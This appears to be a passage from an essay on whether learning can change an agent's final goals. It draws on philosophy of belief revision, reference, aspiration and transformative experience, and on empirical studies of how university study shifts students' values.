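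Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that even the relative probabilities need not stay fixed. In their version of the cinema example, the film is in French or German, and you realise that the language might be easy or difficult. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded and probably picked something easy. You also associate easy language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely, relative to a comedy, than it did before. This breaks the rule that relative probabilities should stay fixed, but it isn't irrational.

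Defenders of the rule can say that you first became aware of a new possibility, which left the relative probabilities unchanged, and then learned something from it. Steele and Stefánsson see no reason to posit the second step, since no new evidence arrived. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, does separate two stages and argues that we need a theory of how awareness changes before we can say how beliefs should change in response.

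Steele and Stefánsson conclude that new ideas change how we understand the old ones, so there is no general way to separate the beliefs that a discovery affects from those it doesn't. A similar problem arises with values. Suppose you valued a French comedy at 10 before you thought about how difficult the language might be. Now you have to value an easy comedy and a difficult one separately, and you can't work out either value from the original 10. The same problem arose with the robot's middle cell.

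In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson take people's ends as given. They argue that if you expect greater awareness alone to reverse one of your preferences, you shouldn't hold that preference now, because your future self will know everything you know and more. They exclude cases where the experience transforms a person's fundamental values, which are the cases where an agent that protects its goals would see the reversal as a threat and resist it. The AI that stops believing in souls has to replace old concepts with better ones, not just add new ones, and Steele and Stefánsson suggest that this kind of change may lie outside decision theory altogether.

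### Did the concept refer to the new thing all along?

Perhaps replacing a concept doesn't change the goal, because the old concept already referred to whatever the better theory describes. The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam made this view of reference famous in the 1970s. On this view, people who talked about water before modern chemistry were already talking about H₂O. If so, someone who wants water and then learns that it is H₂O still has the same goal.

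This works well for heat. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, an online article on how values should respond to scientific discoveries, describes people who valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They haven't lost what they valued. Heat still melts ice and flows from hot things to cold ones, and the motion of particles explains how. Anyone who preferred a warm summer to a cold winter can still do so. Similarly, a sock is still a sock after we learn that it is made of threads.

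The example also weakens a conclusion Tegmark draws from the souls case. He argues that, of the goals we can currently program, only those expressed in physical quantities such as energy or entropy are guaranteed to stay well defined, and that we have no reason to think any of them desirable. But a concept that isn't one of a theory's basic quantities can still survive a change of theory if the new theory contains something that plays the same role.

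In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give two exact conditions under which a concept is sure to survive. Temperature in a gas at equilibrium meets both. First, you can determine it from any large enough region of the gas. Second, once you know it, the details of one region give no further information about a distant one. Wentworth and Lorell prove that any other model that makes the same predictions about the regions and fully explains how they are related will contain the information needed to recover the temperature. A concept that explains this relation but doesn't meet the first condition has no such guarantee.

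De Blanc had introduced the problem with the example of an agent that wanted to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and then learned quantum physics. By this result, the agent's goal should survive to the extent that its old theory and quantum physics predict the same observations. The result does not cover an agent that discovers its old predictions were wrong.

The reply fails for souls. If "soul" always referred to whatever makes a person conscious, and this turned out to be brain activity, then the soul stops at death and can't go to heaven. The AI could decide to care about consciousness and give up on heaven, or to value compassion, which it had promoted only as a means. Either would be a new final goal made from pieces of the old one.

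For personal survival, the reply works only while "me" clearly refers to one person, as it does in ordinary life. But if the scanner makes a copy, the person with the old body and the person with the old memories both fit everything the woman had ever meant by the word. Arbital discusses a simpler case, in which people had valued the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing. After discovering that they are different, people might decide that there are two valuable kinds of warmth, or they might come to feel differently about one of them. What the word used to refer to doesn't settle which, because nobody had needed to distinguish the two.

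The reply settles the clear cases of pain. If "pain" refers to whatever happens in a person with a broken leg, and exactly the same thing happens in another animal, then that animal is in pain. But a fish's nervous system is only partly like ours, and our past use of the word doesn't determine how similar the two must be for the fish to count as being in pain.

An agent's values may change even when its concept still refers to the same thing. Arbital compares someone confused by the discovery that heat is the motion of particles with two people who aren't. One now values the motion of particles, and the other has stopped caring about warmth. Both are consistent, so the confused person can't choose between them on grounds of consistency alone. The article recommends continuing to value heat as the more sensible way to resolve the confusion, but it doesn't predict that every agent will do so.

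One participant in the discussion of Dai's essay describes becoming depressed after giving up the belief that the universe has a meaning. After about two weeks, this person concluded that life had no point, but that they cared about things anyway because they were built to, and came to love life more than before. This is only one person's account, but they kept caring about things without finding a new meaning for the lost concept.

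## Coming to value something by learning about it

Learning can leave a goal with nothing to refer to, as with the AI that stopped believing in souls. It also seems able to give people new goals. Kate may have come to love statistics, and people sometimes grow fond of a relative they couldn't stand. Philosophers have described a few such cases in enough detail for us to ask what the person learned, and whether learning it changed anything she wants for its own sake.

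### The mother-in-law

The best-known case comes from Iris Murdoch's essay "The Idea of Perfection", which Philosophy Break's *Iris Murdoch on the Morality of Attention, and the Hostile Mother-in-Law* quotes. A mother, M, is hostile to her daughter-in-law, D, whom she finds good-hearted but unpolished and undignified. M feels that her son has married beneath him, though she behaves beautifully to D. She then begins to suspect that she is being snobbish and narrow-minded, so she makes herself look again, and in time she comes to see D as spontaneous rather than undignified.

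D has done nothing new. Murdoch lets us suppose that D has emigrated or died, so the whole change takes place in M's mind. M's behaviour hasn't changed either, because it was already faultless, and a psychologist who recorded only her behaviour would see no change.

Murdoch thinks M has learned something true. According to *Iris Murdoch*, a study of her moral and political thought, Murdoch identified goodness with the ability to see people as they are, rather than as we fear, expect or want them to be. M already knew how D talked and dressed, but had not seen these things fairly. M might instead have talked herself into liking D. Murdoch replies only that she is imagining a case in which love or justice moved M.

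It is less clear that M has gained a final goal. She already valued fairness when she set out to be fair to D. She may now also want D to be happy for D's own sake, which would be new, but both motives would lead her to behave in much the same way. We would learn more if M still wanted to see D after deciding that fairness required only politeness.

### The music student

In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Callard (2017) distinguishes two ways people change themselves. In self-cultivation, a person changes for the sake of something she already values. For example, Callard gave up vegetarianism while visiting relatives in Hungary, and even tried to start enjoying meat. She did this because refusing their food made her a bad guest, and she valued hospitality throughout. In aspiration, a person tries to acquire a value she doesn't yet have.

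Callard's example of an aspirant is Bill, who has never been a fan of classical music. He takes a music appreciation class, listens to one piece every night before bed and buys a subscription to the symphony. He isn't trying to relax or impress anyone, and all this takes time and money from things he already cares about. He could say he is doing it for the intrinsic value of music, but this would sound hollow, because he doesn't appreciate that value yet.

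If Bill succeeds, he will value music in a demanding sense that Callard adapts from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. He will believe that music is good, respond to it emotionally, see it as giving him reasons to act, and regard all of this as warranted. Most of us believe that opera is valuable but don't value it in this sense. Bill will have learned some facts about music, but mostly how to hear it, and music will have become one of his final goals.

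Callard uses aspiration to fill a gap in Schmidtz's account of how Kate chose surgery. She asks how Kate went from wanting some career to wanting surgery in particular. If Kate picked surgery at random from the careers on offer, she didn't reason her way to it. If she picked it because it would satisfy desires she already had, surgery is only a means to satisfying them. Callard suggests that Kate instead gradually comes to see what is worth caring about in medicine.

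A sceptic can insist that Bill must have had a faint liking for music all along, and that this liking drives him just as hospitality drove Callard. Callard expects this objection and answers it with the example of university students. Many of her own students had never heard of philosophy before they arrived, so a liking for philosophy can't have led them to it. She also argues that teachers don't simply implant the value, because adults have to work out for themselves what matters to them. This second argument is weaker, because teachers could still decide what adults care about, even if it is disrespectful to do so. Callard says that she isn't asking how often a university education works this way.

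In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard introduced a new kind of reason, for people who act on a value while aware that they don't fully appreciate it. Her later book, *Aspiration*, contrasts two music students, whom Katsafanas (2019) names Brad and Jane in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*. Brad wants only a good grade. Jane wants one too, but she would refuse any shortcut to it that didn't help her appreciate music, and she may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony. Callard thinks familiar kinds of reasons can't explain what Jane is doing.

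Katsafanas thinks the familiar kinds of reasons are enough. He once detested running, but he ran because he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and meeting a challenge. Running became easier, he noticed pleasures in it that he had missed, and eventually he loved running itself. At every stage he had ordinary reasons to continue. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, another review of the book, objects that Callard's aspirants feel no desire for the activity, only intellectual respect for it. Most real music students presumably enjoy some of the music, which makes their persistence easier to explain.

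These critics make the change easier to understand without denying that it happens. Katsafanas first ran for the sake of other things and later came to run for its own sake, so he gained a final goal.

### The parent

Bostrom's prospective parent doesn't particularly like children but expects to love her own. She can foresee this change more clearly than Bill can foresee his, though the philosopher L. A. Paul thinks there is a limit to what she can know.

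Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, compares people who are deciding whether to have a first child with Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary has lived all her life in a black-and-white room and knows everything science can tell her about colour, but she learns what it is like to see red only when she leaves. Until then, Paul adds, she can't know whether red will delight or frighten her. In Paul's view, a childless person likewise can't know what having her own child will be like. Becoming a parent may also replace her core preferences. Paul calls an experience transformative if it both teaches a person what she couldn't have known beforehand and replaces her core preferences.

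The parent learns what it is like to have this child, and the child's welfare becomes a final goal, often ahead of older ones. But the learning may not produce the love. In a discussion published in Gelman's *Transformative experiences* (2015), Paul said that the transformative part is forming the attachment between parent and child. This attachment itself changes the parent's preferences, in ways that depend partly on what the child is like. If Paul is right, attachment could explain the new goal without understanding, so parenthood is weaker evidence that understanding creates values than Bill's case is.

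Other philosophers doubt that prospective parents are so ignorant, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several of their objections. Harman argues that someone who has brought up a much younger sibling has at least some evidence of what parenthood is like, and Kind argues that a person with a good enough imagination could imagine it by building on the experience of babysitting. Paul replies to Harman that such a person may already have had the transformative experience. That reply limits the claim to people who have never experienced anything similar. Callard objects to the idea that the change happens in a single leap. According to *Aspiration*, Thomason's review of Callard's book, people who are thinking of having children imagine it, read about it and watch other people's children, and the decision is one moment in a longer transformation.

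According to the Templeton Foundation, Paul and a colleague, Xie, have been surveying expectant parents before and after the birth. They want to find out whether the parents feel they have learned something profound that they couldn't have learned any other way. Parents could feel this and be mistaken, so their answers will be better evidence of what they feel than of what they learned.

Bostrom's prospective parent has to expect that she will love the child, which she can infer from other parents. She doesn't need to know what the love will be like, which is the knowledge Paul says she lacks. Bostrom suggests two reasons why she might welcome the change. She may already want to become someone who cares about another person for that person's own sake. Or she may want the experiences and social role of a parent, and accept new goals as a necessary part of them. Either way, acquiring a new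 final goal would serve one she already has. Paul can agree that such a choice may be rational. Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience* quotes her as saying that her argument rules out only a decision based on imagining what it would be like to have the child.

### Can a belief move anyone?

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that beliefs alone can't motivate action; as Bostrom summarises the view, some desire is always required. Two people may both believe that a glass contains poison, but one puts it down while the other, who wants to die, drinks it. Modern defenders add that we should revise our beliefs to fit the world, whereas our desires give us reason to change the world to fit them. On this view, someone with complete and accurate beliefs but no desires would have no reason to act.

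On this view, there are two possible explanations for Bill's case. He may already have had a desire that music turned out to satisfy, such as a wish to be a well-rounded person, which the philosopher Allan Buchanan suggested to Callard. In that case, music was, at least at first, a new means to an old end. Or repeated listening may have given him a new desire, much as repeated tasting can give someone a liking for olives. In either case, Bill's understanding of music did not motivate him without a desire.

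Followers of Murdoch can reply that seeing and feeling don't separate so neatly in M's case, because seeing D justly already includes being moved by her. A Humean will answer that a cold observer could see D just as accurately and feel nothing. Murdoch's followers can say that such an observer hasn't really seen her, but this doesn't settle the dispute unless we can check how well someone sees D without relying on how they feel about her.

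Learning could change goals even if Hume is right. His claim is about what beliefs can do by themselves, and it allows experience to produce new desires. If that happened to Bill, his final goals have changed, even though a cause rather than a reason changed them. Bostrom uses Hume for another purpose, to support his orthogonality thesis. He adds that the thesis could survive if Hume were wrong, because an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs moved it to do.

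### Fixed tastes and growing skill

The strongest denial that Bill's goals have changed comes from the economists Stigler and Becker (1977). In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, they proposed that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". They knew that people who hear more good music tend to want more of it, and tried to explain this without any change of taste.

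In their theory, people use the things they buy, along with their own time and skill, to produce what they ultimately want. Bill has always wanted musical appreciation. He produces it from hours of listening and from "music capital", the training and experience that make listening rewarding. Listening also adds to this capital. As his skill grows, each unit of appreciation takes him less time, so he produces more of it, just as he might eat more fish if it became cheaper.

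Suppose, with invented numbers, that Bill has 200 free hours a year and that an hour of television gives him 3 units of relaxation. An hour of music gives him 1 unit of appreciation in his first year of classes and 5 from the second year onwards. He values a unit of relaxation and a unit of appreciation equally, and this never changes. If he spends his free hours on music instead of television, he gets 400 fewer units in the first year and 400 more in every later year, so over ten years he comes out 3,200 ahead. His tastes have stayed the same, and the first year of music was an investment.

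This explains why Bill would work so hard at something he doesn't yet enjoy, which puzzles Callard. It also explains how he could know that the work would be worthwhile. If everyone has the same tastes, Bill can tell from the pleasure trained listeners get from music what he would get with their training. Katsafanas notices that Callard's aspirants always have such people to learn from, and that none of them aspires to value something no one else values. The same explanation works for M, who has perhaps always wanted good company and has now learned how to find it in D.

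In an article for the Mises Institute, Gene Callahan objects that Stigler and Becker rule out changes of taste by definition, because they count everything we would normally call a change of taste as a change in capital. They partly admit this, saying that their thesis can't be directly proved, that economists should judge it by its usefulness, and that in one sense it is trivial, since it only tells economists to apply their standard logic as widely as possible. It may be a good rule for economists, because it makes them look for hidden costs before they attribute behavior to taste. But a rule for building models can't show that Bill's final goals stayed the same. Stigler and Becker also say they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart, a difference that is hard to account for if everyone has the same tastes.

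### What evidence could decide

Counting the hours Bill listens won't show which account is right. Callard would expect the hours to rise as he comes to care about music. Stigler and Becker allow them to rise or fall, because a skilled listener can get more appreciation from less time. Their theory does predict that people with fewer years ahead of them will invest less in learning to listen. With the numbers above, Bill would just break even if he had two years left. But older people might take up fewer new pursuits for many other reasons.

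Surveys of audiences have the same weakness. *Demand*, a chapter in a handbook of cultural economics, cites Italian data in which people who actively took part in music listened to all kinds, while non-musicians kept to popular music. The musicians may have had more skill, or they may have come to value more kinds of music. They may also have differed from the others before they took up music. The chapter also mentions a model called learning by consuming, in which people discover their tastes through experience. If that model describes Bill, he was wrong about himself, as Kate was in one version of her story.

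A better test would compare students with equal skill. Researchers could train Brad and Jane until they did equally well on a test of following a symphony, then give them the same free time and free tickets. If listening depends only on skill and cost, they should listen about the same amount. If Jane listened far more, Stigler and Becker would have to find some other form of capital that she had and Brad lacked. They could probably think of one, so the researchers would need agreement on the test of skill before seeing the results.

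Another test is to suppose that Bill goes deaf after twenty years of concerts, and an orchestra then asks him for money. If all he ever wanted was his own appreciation of music, his money can no longer buy him any. If he still gives, and does so anonymously so that he gains no credit, he seems to want music to exist for its own sake. A defender of fixed tastes would have to say that he cared about other people's enjoyment all along. That claim can be checked, because if it were true, he should have given to orchestras before he took the class.

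To test the Humean explanation, a researcher would have to look for the earlier desire. If Bill wanted only to be well rounded, he should have been just as happy in the first week to swap his music class for one on painting. If he refused such a swap after a year, even when it would have made him more well rounded, that desire could no longer explain his choice. But his refusal wouldn't show whether understanding or repeated listening had created the new desire. To find out, the researcher would need to compare a group that studied music with one that heard the same pieces equally often without any teaching.

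### When free information is a loss

Decision theory offers a general reason to welcome learning. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and its history. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why we should prefer to bet on a horse using more evidence rather than less, if both probability calculations are correct. Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson, a Polish logician, had published a closely related argument in 1931.

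Suppose you must choose between a risky business and a salaried job. The business is worth 10 to you if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, with equal chances, and the job is worth 6. If you choose now, the business has an expected value of 5, so you take the job and get 6. If you can first find out whether the business would succeed, then half the time you will choose the business and get 10, and half the time you will choose the job and get 6, for an average of 8.

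The general proof has the same structure. Without the information, you have to pick one option whatever the facts are, while with it you can pick the best option for each answer you might receive. Your average result with the information can't be lower than the best average you could get without it, because you could always ignore the answer and do what you would have done anyway. The two averages are equal only if the same option is best whatever you learn.

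But the proof uses the same utilities before and after the learning. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a post by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, points out that the proof also assumes that the information doesn't affect what any option is worth. In one of his examples, you want to read a crime novel for the suspense, so you should refuse if someone offers to tell you who did it, even though the information is free. You would still love suspense after the spoiler, but the novel could no longer provide it. In Stigler and Becker's theory, a music lesson has the opposite effect, because it increases what you get from an hour of listening.

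Now suppose that finding out about the business requires a year-long course, which may also make you want C, a badly paid life in music. You currently value that life at 3.

| What happens | Business would succeed | Business would fail | Average value by your present standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| You choose now | B: 6 | B: 6 | 6 |
| You take the course and keep your values | A: 10 | B: 6 | 8 |
| You take the course and come to prefer C | C: 3 | C: 3 | 3 |

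If the course is certain to change your values, taking it leaves you with half of what you would have had without it. If the probability of that change is p, the course's expected value is 8 − 5p, which is better than 6 as long as p is below 40 percent. So it makes sense to accept a considerable risk of ending up with different goals, for the same reason the agents in the earlier examples accepted risky upgrades.

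This calculation treats 3 as the right value for a life in music, as would an agent that always judges by its present values. Stigler and Becker would say that 3 is what such a life would give you without training. On their view, if it would give you 9 after the course, by the same tastes you have now, the course is a gain and you should be glad to take it. Paul would say that if you have never known anything like that life, you can't get to any number by imagining it. Callard reports the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's view that such a choice involves two personalities, the one you have now and the one you would have afterwards, so judging it by the values of only one is arbitrary.

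## Long-term studies of students and their values

Cases such as Bill's show that people can gain a final goal by learning, but not how often they do. Social scientists have looked for such changes in larger groups by asking students about their values before and after university. Some have tested whether going to university changes students' values, and others whether what students learn there affects them.

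Graduates in Western democracies tend to be more liberal than other adults on social questions, such as how to punish crime, and more right-wing on economic ones, such as how much to tax the rich. University may have changed them, but there could also be a selection effect, because parents can influence both a child's opinions and her chance of going to university. Graduates also lead different lives afterwards, and a well-paid job may lead someone to dislike high taxes whatever she studied.

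### Following the same people

In *Does university make you more liberal?*, Scott (2022) used the 1970 British Cohort Study, which has followed people born in a single week of 1970, to remove the differences that existed before university. Scott looked at authoritarianism, racial prejudice and economic values. People score high on authoritarianism if they put social order before individual liberty, for example by wanting stiffer sentences for criminals. Racial prejudice means hostility towards people of other races. Economic values run from left to right and cover inequality and the role of the state.

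The method compares each person with themselves at an earlier age. Suppose, with invented numbers, that future graduates average 5 out of 10 for authoritarianism at sixteen and 3 at thirty, while everyone else averages 6 and then 5.5. The two groups are 2.5 points apart at thirty, but they were already 1 point apart before anyone went to university. The graduates' average fell by 2 points and the others' by 0.5, so the estimated effect of a degree is a drop of 1.5 points.

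Scott found that getting a degree made people less authoritarian, less racially prejudiced and more right-wing on economics, with the largest effect on authoritarianism. The changes appeared soon after university, and people's values then stayed much the same for the rest of the period. The main calculation used only 1,520 people. To allow for those who had dropped out of the survey, Scott estimated the missing answers and repeated the calculation for 15,874 members of the cohort.

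This comparison removes the influence of anything about a person that stays constant, such as her sex or her parents' class, provided that its influence stays constant too. It doesn't account for differences in how people's views were already changing. A girl who has just begun to question her parents' views on crime may be more likely to apply to university, and she might have become more liberal without it. The comparison also counts everything a degree leads to, including a job, a new city and different friends, as an effect of the degree.

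### Comparing brothers and sisters

Simon (2022), in *Demystifying the link between higher education and liberal values*, compared graduates with their siblings. Simon used two linked British surveys that cover everyone aged sixteen or over in a household, and identified siblings who lived together when they joined the survey. Siblings usually share parents, a neighbourhood and a household income. If graduates are more liberal than non-graduates in general, but hardly differ from their own siblings who didn't go to university, upbringing probably explains most of the general difference.

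Simon measured attitudes to gender roles, the environment and the economy on scales from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more liberal or left-wing views. The table shows how far graduates scored above or below non-graduates. The middle column adjusts for the family background, early attitudes and later occupation that the surveys recorded. The last column compares siblings. Its bracketed ranges, calculated from Simon's standard errors, show which true values would fit the data reasonably well.

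| Attitude | Simple difference | After allowing for recorded background | Between siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender roles | +0.43 | +0.18 | +0.05 (−0.08 to +0.18) |
| Environment | +0.37 | +0.14 | −0.12 (−0.35 to +0.11) |
| Economy | −0.13 | −0.05 | −0.01 (−0.16 to +0.14) |

Comparing siblings reduced the apparent effect of university on views about gender roles by 71 percent, even after the usual adjustments for background. The same comparison turned the effect on views about the environment from positive to slightly negative. Simon concludes that graduates' distinctive views come mostly from their early lives and their later jobs, and that university has only a small effect.

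The sibling estimates are very uncertain, however. None is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the one for the environment relies on 268 people. The range for gender roles extends to 0.18, about what the usual method gave, so chance could explain the whole 71 percent reduction. Simon accepts that the methods' ranges overlap, but argues that the effects on gender roles and the environment would have been statistically significant in a sample as large as the full survey. This assumes more siblings would have produced the same estimates, which we can't know from so few.

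Siblings also influence each other. If a student comes home with new ideas about housework and persuades her brother, the comparison will miss the effect on both of them. Something also usually explains why one sibling went to university and the other didn't. Simon allowed for birth order and test scores, but a difference in curiosity, for instance, could have affected both the decision to go and the siblings' attitudes.

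Scott's comparison removes the effect of a person's lasting temperament, which siblings may not share, while Simon's removes family influence that grows over time, as when the children of liberal parents all become more liberal in their twenties, with or without a degree. Simon also subtracts the effect of occupation and Scott does not, which may be why Scott found that graduates moved to the right on economics and Simon found almost no difference. Scott mentions earlier research on the 1970 cohort in which much of graduates' economic conservatism disappeared once the researcher allowed for their income and occupation.

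They also studied different attitudes and mostly different generations, so both could be right. Their results are compatible with university having a modest effect on social attitudes, much smaller than the raw difference between graduates and non-graduates.

### Better reasoning or new surroundings

If university changes people's attitudes, it might do so by improving their thinking. Education may teach people to organise information and reason flexibly, and so to apply a principle such as tolerance to groups they had never considered. On another theory, a degree makes people feel in control of their lives, so they find people unlike themselves less threatening. Or students may pick up values from the lecturers, friends and towns around them.

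Simon, Devine and Furlong (2025), in *What drives the link between university study and attitudinal change?*, looked for signs that other people influence students' attitudes. They used a British panel survey that repeatedly questioned the same people between 2014 and 2024, and compared 6,642 people who gained a degree in that time with 77,175 who had none. Influence from other people should vary with where students study, whereas better reasoning or a greater sense of control should affect them in much the same way everywhere.

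Students moved slightly to the left on economics and became slightly more liberal on social questions. The economic shift was larger among those who left home to study, attended a university with a single campus, or lived in a university town or a cosmopolitan part of London. Simon and colleagues had expected students of the humanities and social sciences to become liberal faster than the rest, but social attitudes changed more among students of science, technology and other subjects. Humanities students may have had less room to change because they tend to be more liberal when they arrive.

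These differences suggest that surroundings matter. They don't rule out that better reasoning also has an effect, because an effect shared by all students wouldn't show up in a comparison between them.

The leftward shift on economics may not contradict Scott's finding, because Scott followed people long after they graduated, when many were earning good salaries. Attitudes that shift during a degree could shift back afterwards. Scott's graduates also belonged to an earlier generation.

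### Opinions and goals

None of these attitudes is a final goal. If Kate supports long prison sentences because she thinks they prevent crime, and a criminology lecturer convinces her that they don't, her authoritarianism score will fall, but she will still want less crime. Similarly, someone may stop objecting to mothers going out to work after learning that their children do no worse. Scott's measure of racial prejudice probably comes closest to measuring a final goal, since it partly reflects whose welfare a person cares about, but prejudice may also depend on false beliefs about other people.

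To measure goals more directly, many researchers use a theory that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. Schwartz describes values as broad goals that guide people in many situations, and distinguishes ten of them: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Adults rated these same ten values in the study of the end of history illusion. Benevolence is concern for the people one knows, and universalism is concern for everyone and for nature.

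Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, with compatible ones next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Achievement and power are neighbours, since someone who pursues success may also enjoy status. Universalism and benevolence are opposite them, because chasing status often leaves less time and money for others. Researchers can therefore test the theory's prediction that people who come to care more about wealth will tend to care less about strangers.

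A shift in students' values means less if all adults' values are changing anyway. Scott reviews evidence on political values, which become fairly stable after early adulthood. In one analysis of a long-running American survey, people over 30 gave very consistent answers over time, except on issues such as gay marriage, where opinion changed across the whole country. Schwartz's values might be more or less stable than political ones. Someone can keep the same view of taxes all her life and still come to care more about security and less about excitement.

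Stability can also mean either that people stay in the same order relative to one another or that their ratings stay the same. Suppose three friends rate the importance of security at 2, 3 and 4 when they are thirty, and at 3, 4 and 5 when they are fifty. The two sets of ratings are perfectly correlated because the friends are still in the same order, even though all three now care more about security.

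### What students study

In *Changing Minds*, Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer (2025) analysed surveys of about 300,000 students at 477 US colleges, taken when the students arrived and again around graduation. The surveys covered many subjects, including family background and politics, and asked students to rate the importance of various life goals from "not important" to "essential". The study therefore covers both opinions and something closer to values.

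Students who choose business are, on average, already further to the right politically when they arrive. So the two economists compared students who arrived with similar politics, similar life goals and the same intended subject, but graduated in different subjects. The next table gives the results for five life goals in standard deviations. The first column of figures shows how natural science students changed on average during college. The other columns show how much higher or lower than them similar students ended up if they studied something else.

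| Life goal | Change among natural science students | Business and economics, compared with science | Social sciences, compared with science | Humanities and arts, compared with science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being well off financially | −0.28 | +0.32 | +0.08 | −0.03 |
| Helping others in difficulty | +0.11 | −0.09 | +0.10 | −0.02 |
| Influencing social values | +0.11 | +0.08 | +0.34 | +0.23 |
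| Raising a family | +0.05 | +0.08 | +0.02 | −0.07 |
| Finding a meaningful philosophy of life | +0.22 | −0.05 | +0.03 | +0.15 |

Studying business and economics had its largest effect, 0.32, on how much graduates cared about being well off. If the answers followed a bell curve, the typical business graduate would give being well off more weight than roughly 63 percent of similar science graduates did. The effect on helping others was much smaller, and Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer round it to −0.10 in their introduction. On the same assumption, the typical business graduate would give helping others less weight than roughly 54 percent of similar science graduates did.

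Science students came to care less about money during college, by 0.28 standard deviations (first column). A similar student who took business instead would have hardly changed, by about −0.28 + 0.32, or +0.04. Her interest in helping others would also have stayed about the same, while the science student's grew. The subject makes a difference, but business courses may leave students' values mostly unchanged rather than make them greedy.

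A student may also change her subject because her values have changed. Suppose she arrives intending to study biology, discovers in her first year that she cares about money, and switches to finance. Her answers on arrival wouldn't show this, so the comparison would count the change in her values as an effect of studying finance. Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer checked for this problem in their results on political views by using the subject students had planned to study when they arrived, which later events can't have influenced. The effects were slightly larger than before. This helps, but the check covers students' politics, not how much they care about money.

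The economists also studied 104 colleges that had suddenly expanded their business and economics programmes, apparently often because of a donation. Applicants' political views didn't change when the programmes expanded. The share of students graduating in these subjects rose by about four percentage points, and graduates' politics moved to the right by 0.05 standard deviations on average. Graduates also cared more about being well off, but this result could have been due to chance (p ≈ 0.11). The strongest evidence on how much students value money therefore still comes from comparing students who gave similar answers on arrival.

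Only about 29 percent of the students who answered the first survey also answered the second, partly because many American students never finish college. Among students planning to study the same subject, those who answered only the first survey had similar politics on arrival to those who answered both. They might still have changed differently afterwards, but their later views were not recorded.

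### What the students may have picked up

A business student's values could change because of her courses, her classmates or the salary she expects. Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer tested each explanation, using political opinions as the outcome.

To test the influence of classmates, the economists used chance differences from year to year in how conservative a college's new business students were. If students copied each other, those who arrived with unusually conservative classmates should have graduated more conservative, but they did not. The economists calculate that classmates' influence could account for at most about 6 percent of the political difference between studying business or economics and studying the humanities or social sciences. They acknowledge that other researchers have found stronger effects among students who live together.

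To test whether expected salaries explained the effect, the economists compared colleges where graduates in a subject earned more with those where they earned less. The subject had much the same effect on students' politics at both. If students were simply voting according to their expected income, the 2008 financial crisis should also have made finance students more supportive of taxing the rich, but the economists found no clear sign of this.

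The remaining explanation was teaching. The study had no direct measure of what lecturers said, so it used the political views of each department's staff. Students in departments whose staff were one standard deviation further left graduated about 0.08 standard deviations further left in the humanities and about 0.07 in the social sciences. There was no clear effect in business and economics. The evidence for teaching is therefore weakest in the subjects that had the largest effect on how much students valued money. Students could learn to care about salaries from recruitment events and internships rather than from lecturers.

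Some of the changes in political opinion look like ordinary learning. Students in every broad subject group became more likely to want the government to treat climate change as a priority. Science students moved further on this than students in the social sciences and humanities, even though the latter moved to the left on most other questions. The science students may have learned more about the climate. Support for a national health plan fell from 63 to 57 percent among business and economics students and rose from 73 to 75 percent among social science students. The two groups may disagree about what such a plan would do, or they may care about different things.

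The life goals are better evidence about values, but they still mix ends with means. Most people want money at least partly for what it buys. Business students also came to care slightly more about raising a family, compared with science students, so some of them may want a high salary for the sake of future children. Helping others in difficulty is more likely to be a final goal, and the effect of business and economics on that goal was less than a third as large. Response shift is also possible. A student surrounded by future bankers might call money only "somewhat important" and mean what she meant by "very important" at eighteen.

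### A reform across Europe

In 1999, ministers from 29 European countries signed the Bologna Declaration, which led to a common system of degrees and credits. Many countries replaced a single long degree with a bachelor's followed by a master's. The reform also presented university as preparation for work, and internships became much more common in several countries. In *Globalization, Higher Education, and Neoliberal Values*, Giani (2025) asked whether graduates of the new system valued different things.

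Because countries reformed in different years, Giani could compare graduates who had enrolled just before and just after the change. Some of the difference might reflect a general trend among young Europeans, so Giani subtracted the change over the same period in countries that hadn't yet reformed. The data came from the European Social Survey, which asks respondents how much statements based on Schwartz's theory sound like them. These include statements about wanting to be successful and have people recognise it, wanting a lot of money and expensive things, treating everyone in the world equally, and caring for nature.

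About 49 percent of the whole sample gave high importance to status, and about 40 percent to wealth. Among graduates, the reform raised these shares by 5.5 and 3.8 percentage points. These figures make the change look bigger than it was, because they come from sorting people into only two groups. On the full answer scale, Giani found that the importance of each shifted by about 2 percent of the scale's length.

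The reform had no clear effect on the importance of equality or nature. The estimate for equality was a fall of 2 points, but the margin of error means the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of about 4.5 points to a rise of about half a point. Schwartz's circle would lead us to expect some fall when status and wealth become more important, and a small one may have happened, but the data can't confirm it.

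Both groups had degrees, so the difference can't be due to more education. It doesn't seem to be due to more money either. Giani found that the reform hadn't raised graduates' incomes, improved their jobs or protected them from unemployment, although they worked about an hour a week longer. Current students and graduates gave similar answers, which suggests that the change began at university. The change was also stronger in countries where compulsory internships were common.

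The statement about expensive things is a better sign of a final goal than a question about being well off, because it describes someone who wants wealth for its own sake and not just a secure living. The extra hour of work is weak evidence in the same direction. Someone who cares more about success might well work longer for no extra pay, but employers may also have demanded the longer hours.

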